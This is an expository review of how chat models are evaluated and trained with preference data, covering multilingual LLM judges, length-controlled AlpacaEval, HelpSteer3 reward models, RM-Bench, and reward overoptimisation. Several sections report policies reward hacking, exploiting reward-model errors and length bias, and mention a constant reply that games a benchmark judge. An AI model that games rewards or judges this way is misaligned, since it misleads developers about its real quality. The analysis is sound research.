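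Random errors by the judge pull a win rate towards 50%. If a model's reply is better on 70% of prompts, a judge that is right 90% of the time gives it a win rate of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. A judge that is right 60% of the time gives it 54%. The same improvement can therefore look much smaller in Swahili than in Spanish if the judge is less accurate in Swahili. Consistent errors, such as a bias towards long replies, can push the win rate in either direction, and they may matter more where the judge interprets the content less accurately.

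### Agreement with native speakers

Few researchers check their judge in the languages where its accuracy is most in doubt. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with people or known answers in at least one language, but sometimes only in the easiest one. One team built a dialogue judge for five languages and checked it against human ratings only in English. Eight papers had no such comparison, and three of those used judges on replies in low-resource languages.

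The most worrying result is for Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared native speakers' ratings with those of small judge models trained mostly on Russian and English. When the judges compared replies in pairs, with no control for length, they ranked the tested models in the opposite order to the native speakers. When they scored replies one at a time, their ranking matched the speakers', but their scores for language quality had a correlation of only 0.16 with the speakers' (p = 0.11). Larger judges might do better, but GPT-4 Turbo also scored Aya by comparing replies in pairs without controlling for length.

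Judges may struggle with grammar in particular. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) asked more than 50 models whether sentences in 30 languages were grammatical. Linguists had written the sentences around features that English lacks and kept the hardest ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36, and models mostly erred by accepting ungrammatical sentences. Because the sentences were chosen to be difficult, the scores overstate how many errors a judge would miss in ordinary replies. They still cast doubt on how well a judge can apply the Aya prompt's fourth rule, which covers grammar and fluency.

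For translation, Burkert and colleagues avoid the problem by having judges read only English. A model translates an English text into another language, such as Kinyarwanda, and back, and three judges from different companies compare the two English versions. They validated these judges against professional annotators. The method doesn't apply to win rates because an open-ended chat reply has no English original.

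### Multilingual AlpacaEval in 2026

A recent study reports both raw and length-controlled win rates outside English. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, introduce a training method called cross-lingual ranking preference optimisation (CRPO). An ordinary DPO pair has two replies in one language. CRPO gives the policy four replies to each prompt and trains it to rank them in this order:

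1. the chosen reply in the prompt's language;
2. the chosen reply in English;
3. the rejected reply in the prompt's language;
4. the rejected reply in English.

A good English reply ranks above a bad one in the right language, which stops the policy from learning only to match the language. The loss compares all pairs among the four replies and weights mistakes by how much they affect the ranking. For training data, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5-chat translate 3,000 English preference pairs per language.

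They tested the models on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts in translations by GPT-4o, with GPT-5-chat as the judge. The instruction in the judge's prompt is meant to penalise replies in another language. These are the raw win rates for two of their three starting models, with DPO trained on the same data:

| Language | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, CRPO | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
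| Chinese | 60.4% | 62.4% | 56.1% | 63.1% |
| Indonesian | 60.4% | 68.4% | 58.5% | 68.2% |
| Korean | 66.0% | 68.8% | 52.9% | 63.7% |
| Swahili | 47.0% | 62.2% | 27.3% | 52.0% |
| Bengali | 36.9% | 55.7% | 24.6% | 48.6% |

The 68.4% in Indonesian is a small Llama model's win rate against the same model after supervised fine-tuning alone, not against GPT-4 Preview, the public leaderboard's baseline. Hong and colleagues also used translated AlpacaEval prompts, but their baseline was GPT-4 Turbo, so their scores aren't comparable with the table's or the leaderboard's. Within the table, Llama and Mistral have different baselines, and only the two methods for the same starting model and language are directly comparable.

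DPO's results in Swahili and Bengali suggest that preference training can make a model worse in a language it knows poorly. Random judging errors can't explain a win rate of 27%, because they would have pulled it towards 50%. But the judge may have been reacting to the language of the replies, their length or their quality, and Lee and colleagues report no human ratings that would show which.

CRPO also beats DPO on other measures, but the margin varies. On a Swahili reading test, the Llama model scored 49.2% with CRPO and 47.6% with DPO, a much smaller gap than the 15 points in win rate. On Arena-Hard translated into Indonesian, CRPO led by 0.6 points for Llama (61.9% against 61.3%) and 9.5 points for Mistral.

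Lee and colleagues also scored replies with Skywork-Reward-V2, the scalar model that does well on M-RewardBench. They used a different set of prompts and left out Bengali. Across three starting models, three training methods and four languages, the average reward and the win rate agreed in 32 of 36 cases on whether training had helped. Three of the four disagreements were in Swahili. In one of these, CRPO raised Llama 2's average reward from −2.90 to −2.18, but the judge preferred the trained model's replies to the baseline's only 43.7% of the time.

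### Length across scripts

The length-controlled win rates in the five languages are all within 2.6 points of the raw ones. Either the replies were about as long as the baseline's, or the correction did not capture the effect of length. Lee and colleagues don't report the reply lengths or the unit they used to measure them.

The unit matters because the amount of meaning per character varies between scripts. "Artificial intelligence" has 23 characters in English and four in Chinese (人工智能). Software usually counts Hindi vowel signs as separate characters, so हिन्दी ("Hindi") has six. Token counts for the same content also vary between languages, so Dang and colleagues' limit of 512 tokens per reply allows less content in some languages than in others.

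If both replies are in the same language, AlpacaEval's correction largely avoids the problem, because standardising the length difference cancels the unit. But this requires a separate regression for each language. In a pooled regression, a 300-character gap would count the same in Chinese as in English, although it represents far more text in Chinese.

The correction can remove a real improvement when one reply is in the wrong language. In the Korean example above, the new model won 60% because the baseline sometimes answered in English. Those English replies have many more characters than Korean replies with the same content. The new model would therefore win when its reply is much shorter, and the regression would attribute those wins to length and estimate a win rate near 50% at equal length. Excluding wrong-language replies from the regression and reporting their share separately would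 avoid this error.

AlpacaEval's estimates of prompt difficulty may not transfer either. They come from English replies, with GPT-4 Preview as the baseline, and a prompt that is easy for that model in English may be hard for a small model in Bengali.

Lee and colleagues also tested their models on the English AlpacaEval prompts, where length control made a larger difference. Mistral trained with DPO on Bengali and English data won 55.5% of the English comparisons without length control and 47.7% with it. In Bengali, the same model's win rate was 24.6% either way.

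## HelpSteer3: two reward models, one starting policy and a threefold difference in length

*HelpSteer3-Preference*, a study by Nvidia, reports the chat reply lengths that Dang et al. and Lee et al. left out. Nvidia trained one reward model on English preferences and another on preferences in 13 other languages, then used each to train a copy of the same chat model. The policy trained with the English reward model writes replies more than three times as long as the policy trained with the multilingual one, and it scores higher on all three chat benchmarks in the study.

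### The preference data

The dataset contains 40,476 preference pairs in four parts:

| Part | Pairs | Source of the prompts | Annotators hired through |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | WildChat | Scale AI |
| STEM (science, technology, engineering, maths) | 4,918 | WildChat | Scale AI |
| Code | 8,857 | ShareGPT | Scale AI |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | ShareGPT | Translated |

WildChat and ShareGPT are both collections of real ChatGPT conversations, but WildChat's are more recent. Chinese accounts for 30% of the multilingual pairs, and Korean, French and Spanish for about 10% each. The other nine languages are Japanese, German, Russian, Portuguese, Italian, Vietnamese, Dutch, Polish and Indonesian.

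Two different models from a pool of 17 wrote the replies in each pair. Three to five people then each rated one reply as slightly better, better or much better than the other. The team averaged the three judgements that agreed most.

The guidelines put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, which includes formatting that makes a reply easier to read. Annotators should normally not consider length directly, but should slightly prefer the shorter of two tied replies. The penalty for replying in the wrong language depends on the language. An English reply to a Chinese prompt loses 2 points on the five-point coherence scale, on the assumption that the user also reads English, while a Japanese reply loses 4.

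Both reward models start from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and use the Bradley-Terry loss that Wang and colleagues weighted by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference. An older alternative subtracts the same number from the reward difference inside σ, which pushes the two rewards at least that far apart. For a "much better" pair with rewards of 2.1 and 0.9, the weighted loss is 0.79 and the older loss is 1.95. On RewardBench, the older loss did no better than the unweighted Bradley-Terry loss.

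When English and multilingual pairs are in the same training set, the weights probably make an English pair count for more on average than a multilingual one. Scale AI's annotators mostly called one reply "better", while Translated's annotators mostly judged the replies to be at or near a tie. The Nvidia team suggests that the two companies may train their annotators differently, or that the older multilingual prompts were easier.

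### Concise right answers against verbose wrong ones

The Nvidia team didn't test its reward models on RewardBench, because the top models already score above 95% and a reward model can get some of the pairs right from the layout alone. In the maths items, the correct solutions put the final answer in a box and the wrong ones put it after a line reading "# Answer". M-RewardBench uses translations of the same pairs, so this difference in layout may be another reason accuracy on its Reasoning part barely fell outside English.

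*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is designed to remove such shortcuts. It has 1,327 prompts on chat, code, maths and safety, each with a right and a wrong reply. In most cases GPT-4o wrote both. For the chat items, Liu and colleagues took factual questions from AlpacaEval, had GPT-4o add errors to its own correct replies, and asked people to check the results. GPT-4o then rewrote every reply in three styles: a concise summary, detailed plain text, and detailed text with markdown (the markup for headings, bold text and lists). In the chat items, the concise replies average 40 tokens and the detailed ones 350 to 490.

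Each prompt has three right replies and three wrong ones, which make nine comparisons. In three "normal" comparisons, both replies have the same style. In three "easy" ones, the right reply is more detailed or more heavily formatted, and in three "hard" ones, the wrong reply is more detailed or more heavily formatted. A reward model that always gave the higher score to the more detailed or formatted reply would get 100% on the easy pairs and 0% on the hard ones.

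In one example, a question about Schrödinger's cat, the scalar reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct answer a score of 4.48. It gave 4.47 to a version that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", and 4.66 to the same wrong answer with an extra clause at the end. When Liu and colleagues published the benchmark, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading scalar model, got 46.6% of the hard pairs right, which is worse than guessing.

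The table compares the scores of Nvidia's two new reward models with those of Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. Wang and colleagues had trained that model on HelpSteer2, and it led RewardBench in October 2024 with a score of 94.1.

| RM-Bench | English | Multilingual | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 75.4 | 86.2 | 70.7 |
| Maths | 84.5 | 82.4 | 64.3 |
| Code | 69.3 | 66.8 | 57.4 |
| Safety | 90.4 | 94.1 | 90.3 |
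| Easy pairs | 92.1 | 86.5 | 92.2 |
| Normal pairs | 85.7 | 85.4 | 76.8 |
| Hard pairs | 71.1 | 80.0 | 48.0 |
| Overall | 79.9 | 82.4 | 70.7 |

The English and multilingual reward models are equally good at finding the error when both replies have the same style. With two concise replies, the English model picks the right one 84.6% of the time and the multilingual model 84.7%. Making the wrong reply verbose lowers the English model's accuracy by 24.8 points and the multilingual model's by only 6.4. Adding markdown to the verbose wrong reply lowers accuracy by another 4.9 and 1.6 points, respectively.

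The multilingual model's overall lead is less solid than its lead on hard pairs. The overall score weights the four subjects equally, so the 129 chat prompts count as much as the 529 maths prompts. The multilingual model's advantage in chat accounts for its entire overall lead. If every prompt counted equally, it would score about 84.0 and the English model about 83.0. The English model leads on JudgeBench (73.7% to 69.4%), which also tests whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding.

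The multilingual model's strong performance is still striking, because RM-Bench is in English and the model was trained on no English preference pairs. Earlier experiments showed that preferences can transfer from English to other languages, and this result shows transfer in the opposite direction.

Some hard pairs in RM-Bench set an accurate 40-token summary against a 400-token explanation containing an error, and the benchmark always counts the summary as better. This rule is sensible for factual questions, but a user who wanted an explanation might reasonably prefer the longer reply if the error is minor.

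### Tracing the length bias to the data

In every part of the dataset, the preferred replies are longer on average than the rejected ones, but the difference is much smaller in the multilingual part. The Nvidia team also trained separate reward models on the General, STEM and Code parts, which makes it possible to compare each part's length difference with the behaviour of the model trained on it:

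| Training data | Extra length of preferred replies | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 3.6% | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| General | 8.7% | 90.4 | 67.5 |
| STEM | 10.6% | 90.6 | 70.1 |
| Code | 19.4% | 94.0 | 52.2 |

The reward model trained on the part with the smallest length difference is misled least by style, and the one trained on the part with the largest is misled most. But the General and STEM models rank in the opposite order on hard pairs from what their length differences would predict. The English reward model, trained on all three English parts, also does better on hard pairs (71.1) than any of the three separate models. Length in the training data therefore can't be the only cause.

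A longer preferred reply isn't necessarily a sign of bias either. The coding guidelines instructed annotators to consider whether the code had enough comments, which are a good reason for a reply to be longer. A reward model trained on those pairs can't easily learn that annotators preferred the comments rather than the length.

The 3.6% figure may also understate how much annotators preferred longer replies in languages other than English. *HelpSteer3-Preference* measures length in characters, and almost half of the multilingual pairs are in Chinese, Korean or Japanese. English replies to these prompts use more characters, and annotators mark them down for being in the wrong language, so they raise the average length of rejected replies. If 3% of the rejected replies were in English and each was 1,200 characters longer than it would have been in the right language, the measured difference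 would be about half the true one. The paper doesn't report the share of replies in the wrong language.

The explanation fits formatting less well than it fits length. In the multilingual part, preferred replies have 263% more headings and 77% more bold text than rejected ones, larger differences than in any English part. Yet markdown influences the multilingual reward model less than it influences the English one.

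Adding multilingual pairs to the English ones did little to reduce the bias. A scalar reward model trained on the whole dataset scored 71.9 on hard pairs and 78.5 overall, and both the English and the multilingual model scored higher overall. The English pairs are 80% of the data and probably have larger weights, so they may dominate the training.

Generative reward models trained on the same data differed less, scoring 72.1 on hard pairs after English training and 75.1 after multilingual training. But they need over 100 times as much compute per judgment as scalar models, which the Nvidia team considers impractical for RLHF.

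### Three policies from one starting model

The HelpSteer3 team used RLOO to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct separately against the English, multilingual and comparison reward models, then tested the resulting models on MT Bench, WildBench and Arena-Hard. MT Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, and GPT-4 Turbo grades the replies from 1 to 10. WildBench has 1,024 tasks from real users, and a judge grades each reply separately. The team left out AlpacaEval because many recent models can do well on its simpler prompts, such as "Who is Larry Page?"

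The last four columns describe the average Arena-Hard reply:

| Policy | MT Bench | Arena-Hard | WildBench | Characters | Headings | Bold passages | List items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.29 | 62.4 | 52.5 | 3,020 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 10.2 |
| English reward model | 9.24 | 87.0 | 60.0 | 10,203 | 9.0 | 20.1 | 23.7 |
| Multilingual reward model | 8.81 | 69.8 | 55.5 | 2,946 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 8.4 |
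| Comparison reward model | 9.04 | 80.7 | 58.9 | 3,558 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 15.7 |

The multilingual run is the best evidence of an improvement that doesn't depend on length. Its Arena-Hard score rose by 7.4 points, more than sampling error can explain, while the replies became 2.5% shorter and had fewer lists and less bold text. Only headings increased. The judge must have preferred something else about these replies, not necessarily their accuracy.

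The English run gained 24.6 points on Arena-Hard while its replies grew by 238%. The scores alone can't show how much of the gain came from better content, and a length-control regression wouldn't help much with replies this long.

The comparison run suggests that most of the gain was possible without such long replies. It achieved 74% of the English run's improvement on Arena-Hard, 79% on MT Bench and 85% on WildBench, while its Arena-Hard replies grew by only 18%. On WildBench, the English policy scored 1.1 points higher than the comparison policy but wrote 13,133 characters per reply, compared with 4,154. Most of that lead comes from coding tasks (62.0 against 57.6), and the comparison reward model's training data left out code. But the comparison policy also uses more than twice as much bold text as the starting model and four times as many headings, so formatting may have contributed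 to its scores.

The English reward model's length bias could explain the long replies, but the comparison reward model provides evidence against this. Style misleads the comparison model far more on RM-Bench (it scores 48.0 on hard pairs, against 71.1 for the English model), yet its policy's replies hardly grew.

Training length may explain the difference. The English run lasted 430 steps, the comparison run 100 and the multilingual run 90. At 64 prompts per step, the English policy trained on about 27,500 prompts and the multilingual one on about 5,800. The English run also used a lower learning rate, because a first attempt at the rate used for the other two collapsed around step 140. The prompts differed too, since each policy trained on those from its own reward model's data. The reply lengths at step 100 of the English run would show whether the reward model or the longer training matters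 more. The team saved a checkpoint every five steps but doesn't report those lengths.

Whatever the cause, the policy's replies were far longer than those its reward model had learned from. Preferred replies in the General part average 1,803 characters with a standard deviation of 1,310, so the average Arena-Hard reply, at 10,203 characters, is more than six standard deviations above that average. The English reward model had learned from few if any human judgements of replies that long. The Nvidia team makes a similar point, that online reinforcement learning lets the policy exploit a mild preference until its replies are longer than is typical of the training data.

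Some replies were probably also cut off, because the team capped WildBench replies at 4,096 tokens. At about four characters per token, the English policy's average reply is around 3,300 tokens, so many must have come close to the limit. The reported growth in length may therefore be too small.

All three benchmarks test the policies in English, so the results don't show whether the multilingual reward model improved replies in languages such as Korean or Polish. Improving those replies is presumably the main reason to collect preferences in those languages.

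### The case for the extra sections

The Nvidia team argues that some of the extra text is useful. Their example is a request for a folk melody in ABC notation, which writes music as letters and numbers. The policy trained with the multilingual reward model gives a tune and a short explanation. The one trained with the English reward model adds an introduction to the notation, reasons for the musical choices, software for playing the tune, and tips for composing another.

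A beginner may need all of this, and skipping a section on a screen is easier than asking a follow-up question. The annotators for the General part didn't need special expertise, so the team suspects that many of them preferred replies written for beginners. The team also concedes that some of the extra text won't be useful to real users, and suggests that future models adapt their replies to what the user already knows.

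The replies give some support to both sides. In 4/4 time a bar holds eight eighth notes. Most bars in the shorter reply's tune contain only six, while the longer reply gets the count right in 12 of its 14 bars. But the longer reply's explanation gives the wrong symbols for sharps and flats, and it calls the final A4 a whole note. With the eighth note as the default length, A4 is a half note. Beginners would benefit most from the explanation, but they are also the least likely to notice these mistakes.

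The study includes no human evaluation of the trained policies, and neither one example nor the annotators' choices are enough to tell whether users benefit. People who prefer responses of 1,800 characters to responses of 1,660 may not want 10,000.

### Why reward-model accuracy predicts training results poorly

The multilingual reward model has the highest RM-Bench accuracy, followed by the English one and the comparison one. Yet the policy trained with the multilingual model scored lowest on all three benchmarks. Liu and colleagues report that RM-Bench accuracy correlates strongly with policy performance after PPO, but these runs don't fit that pattern.

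*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a similar mismatch, in which higher RewardBench scores among top reward models were associated with worse policies after RLHF. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test with a harder benchmark, where most items require a reward model to pick the one correct reply out of four. Across 113 reward models used for best-of-16 selection, accuracy on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected replies.

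They then used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with PPO. The scores below are averages over several standard tests, and the policy scored 54.1 on the PPO tests before training:

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own model family, trained on similar prompts | 50–69 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three deliberately poor ones | 6–42 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
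| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69–73 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 66–67 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Reward models with very low scores gave bad results in PPO, but above a score of about 50, further accuracy made no difference. The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were the most accurate and the best at selecting replies, but the policies trained with them improved by at most 2.3 points. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are both fine-tuned versions of the same base model, so even closely related models can be a poor match. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured accuracy with RM-Bench. They conclude that accuracy is "a prerequisite" for good RLHF training but isn't sufficient.

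A mismatch of this kind doesn't explain the Nvidia results. The English and multilingual reward models start from the same model as the policy, while the comparison reward model starts from that model's predecessor, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. If anything, this should have put the comparison reward model at a disadvantage, but the policy trained with it scored well above the policy trained with the multilingual reward model.

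A better candidate is the size of the differences between rewards, which affects training but not accuracy. If the four replies in the earlier RLOO example had rewards of 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 6, their ranking would be the same, but the signals would be a tenth as large.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, express this as the variance of the reward over the replies that the policy is likely to write:

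$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x, y) - r(x, y'))^2\big],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent replies from the policy to the same prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}[r]^{-1/3}$. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, this minimum is ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant doesn't fully solve the problem. A reward model can spread benchmark replies widely and still give nearly equal scores to the replies of one particular policy.

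To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with RLOO, using ArmoRM as a proxy for true human preferences. They compared six training rewards. One ranked replies exactly as ArmoRM did but had a variance of 0.111, while the other five were 59% to 66% accurate on the policy's own replies and had variances of 0.314 to 0.630. The perfectly accurate reward raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own replies. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

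The negative correlation is based on only six rewards and depends partly on the one with perfect accuracy, which the researchers built to make the point. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs, because of reward overoptimisation. In another experiment, with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own reward but not in the true reward. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy.

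This theory may explain why the English reward model had such a large effect. A policy's replies to one prompt differ in length, so a reward model that favours length will give them more widely spread scores. Training then moves faster, but partly toward longer replies. The multilingual reward model lacks most of this preference and learned from milder judgements, so it may give the same replies scores that are closer together. *HelpSteer3-Preference* doesn't report the variance of any of its reward models' scores, so this remains a guess. Testing it would take little compute, since it only requires scoring several of the starting model's replies to each of a few hundred prompts.

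The benchmark judges may also favor length and formatting, in which case they would reward the English policy for the same bias. Both explanations could be true, and the published scores don't separate them.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own starting model, instead of downloading the finished reward model. That avoids a mismatch between the reward model and the policy, but it doesn't prevent a length bias. Nvidia's English and multilingual reward models share a recipe and a starting model, and they differ in sensitivity to length because of their preference pairs.

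## A 2026 training run in which reward rose and the win rate fell

Training against Nvidia's English reward model more than tripled the length of a policy's replies, but Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe a run in which replies became shorter. The win rate in that run rose at first, then fell later in training while the reward kept rising.

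The policy was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter chat model. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the scalar model that got fewer than half of RM-Bench's hard pairs right. The paper's appendix says the prompts came from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, but its main text says this policy trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data.

Qi and colleagues compared GRPO with their own algorithm, DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimisation). PPO and GRPO stop raising or lowering a token's probability once it has changed by more than a set percentage, such as 20%, since the policy wrote the replies. DPPO limits the absolute change in probability instead, so rare tokens can become many times more likely, but the probability of common ones can't change much at once.

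DPPO's average reward was 51.3 at step 150 and 70.3 at step 450. GRPO's was 36.7 and 45.2. The AlpacaEval results are for step 150:

| Model | Length-controlled | Raw | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.4% | 69.4% | 3,147 |
| GRPO | 77.1% | 72.2% | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 80.9% | 79.9% | 2,003 |

Qi and colleagues chose step 150 because later checkpoints had higher rewards but lower AlpacaEval scores. They call this reward hacking, meaning that the policy had learned to exploit errors in the reward model. They don't give the later scores, so we can't tell how far the win rate fell.

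The reward gaps seem too large to be credible. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reply that scores 19 points higher than another should win with odds of about 170 million to 1. Even at step 150, DPPO's average reward was 14.6 points above GRPO's, which implies odds of about 2 million to 1, yet their raw win rates were only 8 percentage points apart. No set of human choices could justify odds that extreme, so the reward model was probably scoring replies unlike any it was trained on.

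### Shorter replies and a larger corrected gain

DPPO shortened the average reply by 36% and GRPO by 44%, so the raw win rate understates the improvement if the judge favours long replies. DPPO raised the raw win rate by 10.6 points and the length-controlled win rate by 21.5, while GRPO raised them by 2.8 and 17.7.

GRPO's raw gain could be sampling error, so the case that it improved the policy depends almost entirely on the length correction. The starting model's replies were 54% longer than the baseline's. In Hu and colleagues' test of GPT-4 Preview against itself, replies about 49% longer than usual had a corrected win rate of 51.0%, close to the ideal 50%. This is some evidence that the correction works at this length, although it may work less well for a model whose replies are always long.

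The preference data may explain why the replies shrank. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that preferred examples in a version of Skywork's data average 623 tokens and rejected ones 707. But a reward model they trained on the same data still gave longer replies higher scores on RM-Bench, with a correlation of 0.53 between length and score. The findings are compatible if reward rises with length up to a point and then falls, since RM-Bench's detailed chat replies are much shorter than 3,147 characters.

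### Picking the checkpoint with the benchmark

A developer who looked only at the reward would have kept the step-450 model. Qi and colleagues avoided that mistake by using AlpacaEval to pick a checkpoint, but they then reported that checkpoint's score on the same benchmark.

Luck probably added little to the reported win rate. Near 80%, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so picking the best of three equally good checkpoints would overstate the win rate by about 1.2 points on average if their errors were independent. The larger problem is that AlpacaEval was used to decide when to stop, which made it part of the training procedure. The improvement in reward carried over to AlpacaEval only up to step 150, so the later checkpoints limit Qi and colleagues' conclusion that it carries over to an external benchmark. Choosing the checkpoint with a separate set of prompts and a different judge,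 then reporting AlpacaEval, would have been a stronger test. Publishing the scores of every checkpoint would have been better still.

The choice of step also affects the comparison between algorithms, because a faster algorithm reaches and passes its best checkpoint sooner. GRPO had a lower reward at step 450 than DPPO had at step 150, so it may have needed more steps to reach the same win rate. Qi and colleagues don't say whether GRPO's win rate also fell later.

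DPPO's limit on each update doesn't prevent this. It restricts how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current replies, but many small moves can still take it a long way from the starting model. The DPPO objective has no KL penalty to discourage that drift. In one of the paper's RLHF runs, the 20 most likely tokens at each step held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps, a sign that the policy's replies were becoming less varied.

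### What 80.9% means against a 2023 baseline

Qi and colleagues describe 80.9% as a new record on AlpacaEval's community leaderboard. It is strange for a model as small as Qwen3-4B to hold that record. The baseline, GPT-4 Preview, dates from November 2023, and Qwen3-4B already beat it in 69% of comparisons before this training.

A recent small model may really write better replies than GPT-4 Preview to AlpacaEval's easy, single-turn requests. That wouldn't mean it knows more or would do better on hard problems. The record also doesn't mean that larger current models would score lower, because the leaderboard includes only models that developers submit.

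The same improvement also moves the win rate less near the top of the scale. A gain of 0.3 in log odds raises a win rate from 50% to 57%, from 80.9% to 85%, or from 95% to 96%. Version 1 of AlpacaEval had this problem before its designers replaced the baseline.

The highest scores are also hard to trust without other evidence, since the constant, irrelevant reply scored 86.5% in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. Nothing suggests that the DPPO model's score came from that kind of exploit.

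### Reward overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard study of this pattern. Asking people to judge every checkpoint would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. The gold model labelled about 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

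The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold reward with the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The constant $a$ sets how quickly the gold reward improves at first, and $b$ how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

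$$\ln d = \frac{a}{b} - 1.$$

With $a$ = 0.9 and $b$ = 0.3, the gold reward peaks at 2.2 when $d$ is 7.4, a KL divergence of about 55. It falls to 1.3 by $d$ = 15 and is back to zero, its level before training, at $d$ = 20. The proxy reward does not show this decline.

For best-of-n selection, the fitted curve is $d(a - b\,d)$, which peaks at $d = a/2b$. Larger proxy models and more preference data raised the peak in both cases. In the reinforcement learning runs, adding a KL penalty had roughly the same effect as stopping earlier, and didn't improve the gold reward at a given distance from the starting model.

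The DPPO run has the same general shape if AlpacaEval replaces the gold reward, and so does AlpacaFarm's PPO run. The comparison is loose, though, because Gao and colleagues could define the gold reward as the truth, whereas AlpacaEval's judge makes errors. A falling win rate is good evidence of overoptimisation, but the reward model and judge may share a bias, which makes a rising win rate weaker evidence of progress.

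### How much of the gain was length

Length is the most studied of these shared biases. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues sorted replies into groups by length and compared rewards before and after PPO within each group. This let them separate the reward gain at a fixed length from the gain due to longer replies.

Suppose half of a policy's replies are short, with an average reward of 1, and half are long, with an average of 3. After training, all its replies are long, with an average of 3.2. The overall average has risen by 1.2, from 2 to 3.2, but the average for long replies has risen by only 0.2. The other 1.0 comes from the policy writing long replies more often.

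In two of the three settings that Singhal and colleagues studied, longer replies accounted for most of the gain. They also trained policies on a reward that depended only on length. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* that this reproduced most of the downstream improvement from ordinary reward models. Either the policies had learned little from the reward models except to write more, or the evaluation also favoured length, or both.

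Later results vary more. Length accounted for a third to nearly half of Tülu 2's measured improvement after DPO, according to Hu and colleagues' figures, while the policy in the DPPO run improved as its responses got shorter. Huang and colleagues examined 33 scalar reward models on RewardBench and found an average absolute correlation of 0.29 between reward and length, with wide variation among the models.

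They also used ten of the highest-ranked reward models as AlpacaEval judges and prompted five chat models to be concise or verbose. Scores from six of the reward models varied more with these instructions than GPT-4 Preview's raw judgments did. The spread was 30% to 38% for those six, compared with 28% for GPT-4 Preview, or 11% after AlpacaEval's length correction. Training a policy against one of those six would strongly encourage longer answers.

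### Subtracting the average reward at each length

Huang and colleagues correct the rewards after the reward model has produced them, so they don't need to retrain it or collect new preferences. They assume that a reward is the sum of a true quality score and a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate the bonus, they take a large set of scored replies and find the average reward near each length. They then subtract that average from each reply's reward.

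Suppose a 2,400-character reply has a reward of 5.0 and a 900-character reply to the same prompt has 4.2. Replies of about 2,400 characters average 4.5, and those of about 900 characters average 2.9. Subtracting these averages gives corrected rewards of 5.0 − 4.5 = 0.5 and 4.2 − 2.9 = 1.3, so the shorter reply now ranks higher because it was unusually good for its length.

The main version of the method replaces the simple average with a locally weighted regression. It fits a line around each length, gives more weight to replies close to that length, and reduces the influence of outliers. Correcting 300,000 rewards takes 30 seconds on one processor.

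This version raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 2.93 points across the 33 reward models. With a fixed length penalty applied first, the average gain was 3.11 points, the figure in the paper's abstract. A few models got worse, by about a point at most.

Part of the gain comes from RewardBench itself, where the shorter reply is the correct one in 60% of all pairs and about 90% of the Chat-Hard ones. Almost any correction that lowers the rewards of long replies will therefore help on this test. Huang and colleagues got their best result by subtracting 1.4 times the estimated bonus, which is more than their own theory recommends.

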